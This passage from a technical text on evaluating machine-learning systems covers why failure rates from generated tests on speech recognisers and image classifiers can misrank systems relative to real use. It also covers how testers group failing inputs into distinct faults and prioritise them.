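Speech recognisers rank differently on natural speech depending on the reference transcript and the length of the recordings, so there is no single ranking for generated tests to match. A comparison between generated tests and natural speech has to use recordings that represent the intended use.

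Image classifiers can score lower on a new set of ordinary pictures, even without a search for harmful changes. Guerriero and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues, who found that accuracy on previously unseen pictures was 3% to 15% lower than reported on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% lower on ImageNet. A failure rate measured on a familiar test set can therefore underestimate the failure rate in use, which a generator's success rate overestimates.

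#### Whether generated tests rank systems correctly

Generated tests could still help a buyer choose between two systems if the one with fewer generated failures also failed less in use. This does not follow automatically. Compare the recogniser from the earlier example with a rival that fails on 2% of clean speech and 8% of noisy speech:

| | First recogniser | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on clean speech | 1% | 2% |
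| Failures on noisy speech | 20% | 8% |
| Failures with equal numbers of both | 10.5% | 5% |
| Failure rate in use | 1.95% | 2.3% |

The rival looks twice as good in the balanced test but fails slightly more often in use.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* reports such a reversal for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Adversarial training lowered the failure rate estimated from altered pictures but raised the error on ordinary test pictures from 8.54% to 16.28%, so whether the adversarially trained classifier looks better depends on which pictures are used to test it.

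Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial changes, such as noise, simulated weather and adversarial examples, often carried over little or not at all to natural differences between image collections. The models are now old, but the result is a strong reason not to choose a classifier by its score on generated tests alone.

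No published study seems to rank the same speech recognisers by both generated failures and natural failures in a defined use. Lau and colleagues transcribed human and synthetic readings of the same texts, which would be a good basis for such a study, but they used the pairs to count false alarms. Their five recognisers would also be too few to establish firmly whether the two rankings are related. Two unrelated rankings of five systems would match exactly or differ only by one swap of neighbours about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). With 20 recognisers, agreement this close would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

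### Grouping failures into faults

A developer who receives 2,700 failing recordings wants to know how many separate problems they reveal. In ordinary software, two crashes come from the same fault if correcting one mistake in the code removes both. A neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, so testers usually group failing inputs by similarity and treat each group as a possible fault.

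The simplest way to group failures is by the correct answer and the answer returned, so that all 30 speed-limit signs a classifier labels 80 form one group. Testers of speech recognisers can group failures by pairs of words, such as "asked" and "ask", or by recording conditions. A more automatic way is to represent each failing input as a list of numbers and use a clustering program to group similar lists. Aghababaeyan and Bagherzadeh, for example, clustered misclassified images to estimate the number of faults.

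The number of distinct faults depends on how the failing inputs are grouped. Suppose a classifier confuses speed limits of 30 and 80 on 40 signs in fog and 20 signs at night. Grouping these failures by the two labels gives one fault, while grouping them by conditions gives two. A clustering program may find five if the signs have different backgrounds. Some programs require the tester to set the number of groups in advance, so the count is partly an assumption. Repeatedly mutating the same seed can also produce a large group that contains very little information, such as 127 near-copies of one picture. Counting the seeds in each group as well as the failing inputs helps to reveal this.

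To partly check whether the failures in a group share a cause, a developer can retrain the network on half of them and test whether the other half now pass. But retraining changes weights that the network uses for all inputs, so it can also repair failures in other groups. In the fuzzing experiment by Vekariya and colleagues, retraining on failures found with one coverage criterion repaired most of those found with others. An improvement in one group is therefore weak evidence that its failures share a cause distinct from those of other groups.

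A black-box tester cannot retrain the model but can test the proposed explanation on new inputs. If the group seems to consist of signs in fog, the tester can collect 50 new photographs of signs in fog and 50 of similar signs in clear weather. A much higher failure rate in fog would support the explanation, but it would not show whether the failures are due to the fog itself or to the lower contrast that comes with it.

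The size of a group is a poor guide to which problem to fix first. Suppose 2,000 of the 2,700 failing recordings contain chainsaw noise, which occurs in 0.01% of use. Even if the recogniser fails on every such recording, this group adds only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate. Another 50 contain unusual surnames, which occur in 3% of use and cause a failure a third of the time. This group adds one percentage point, or 100 times as much.
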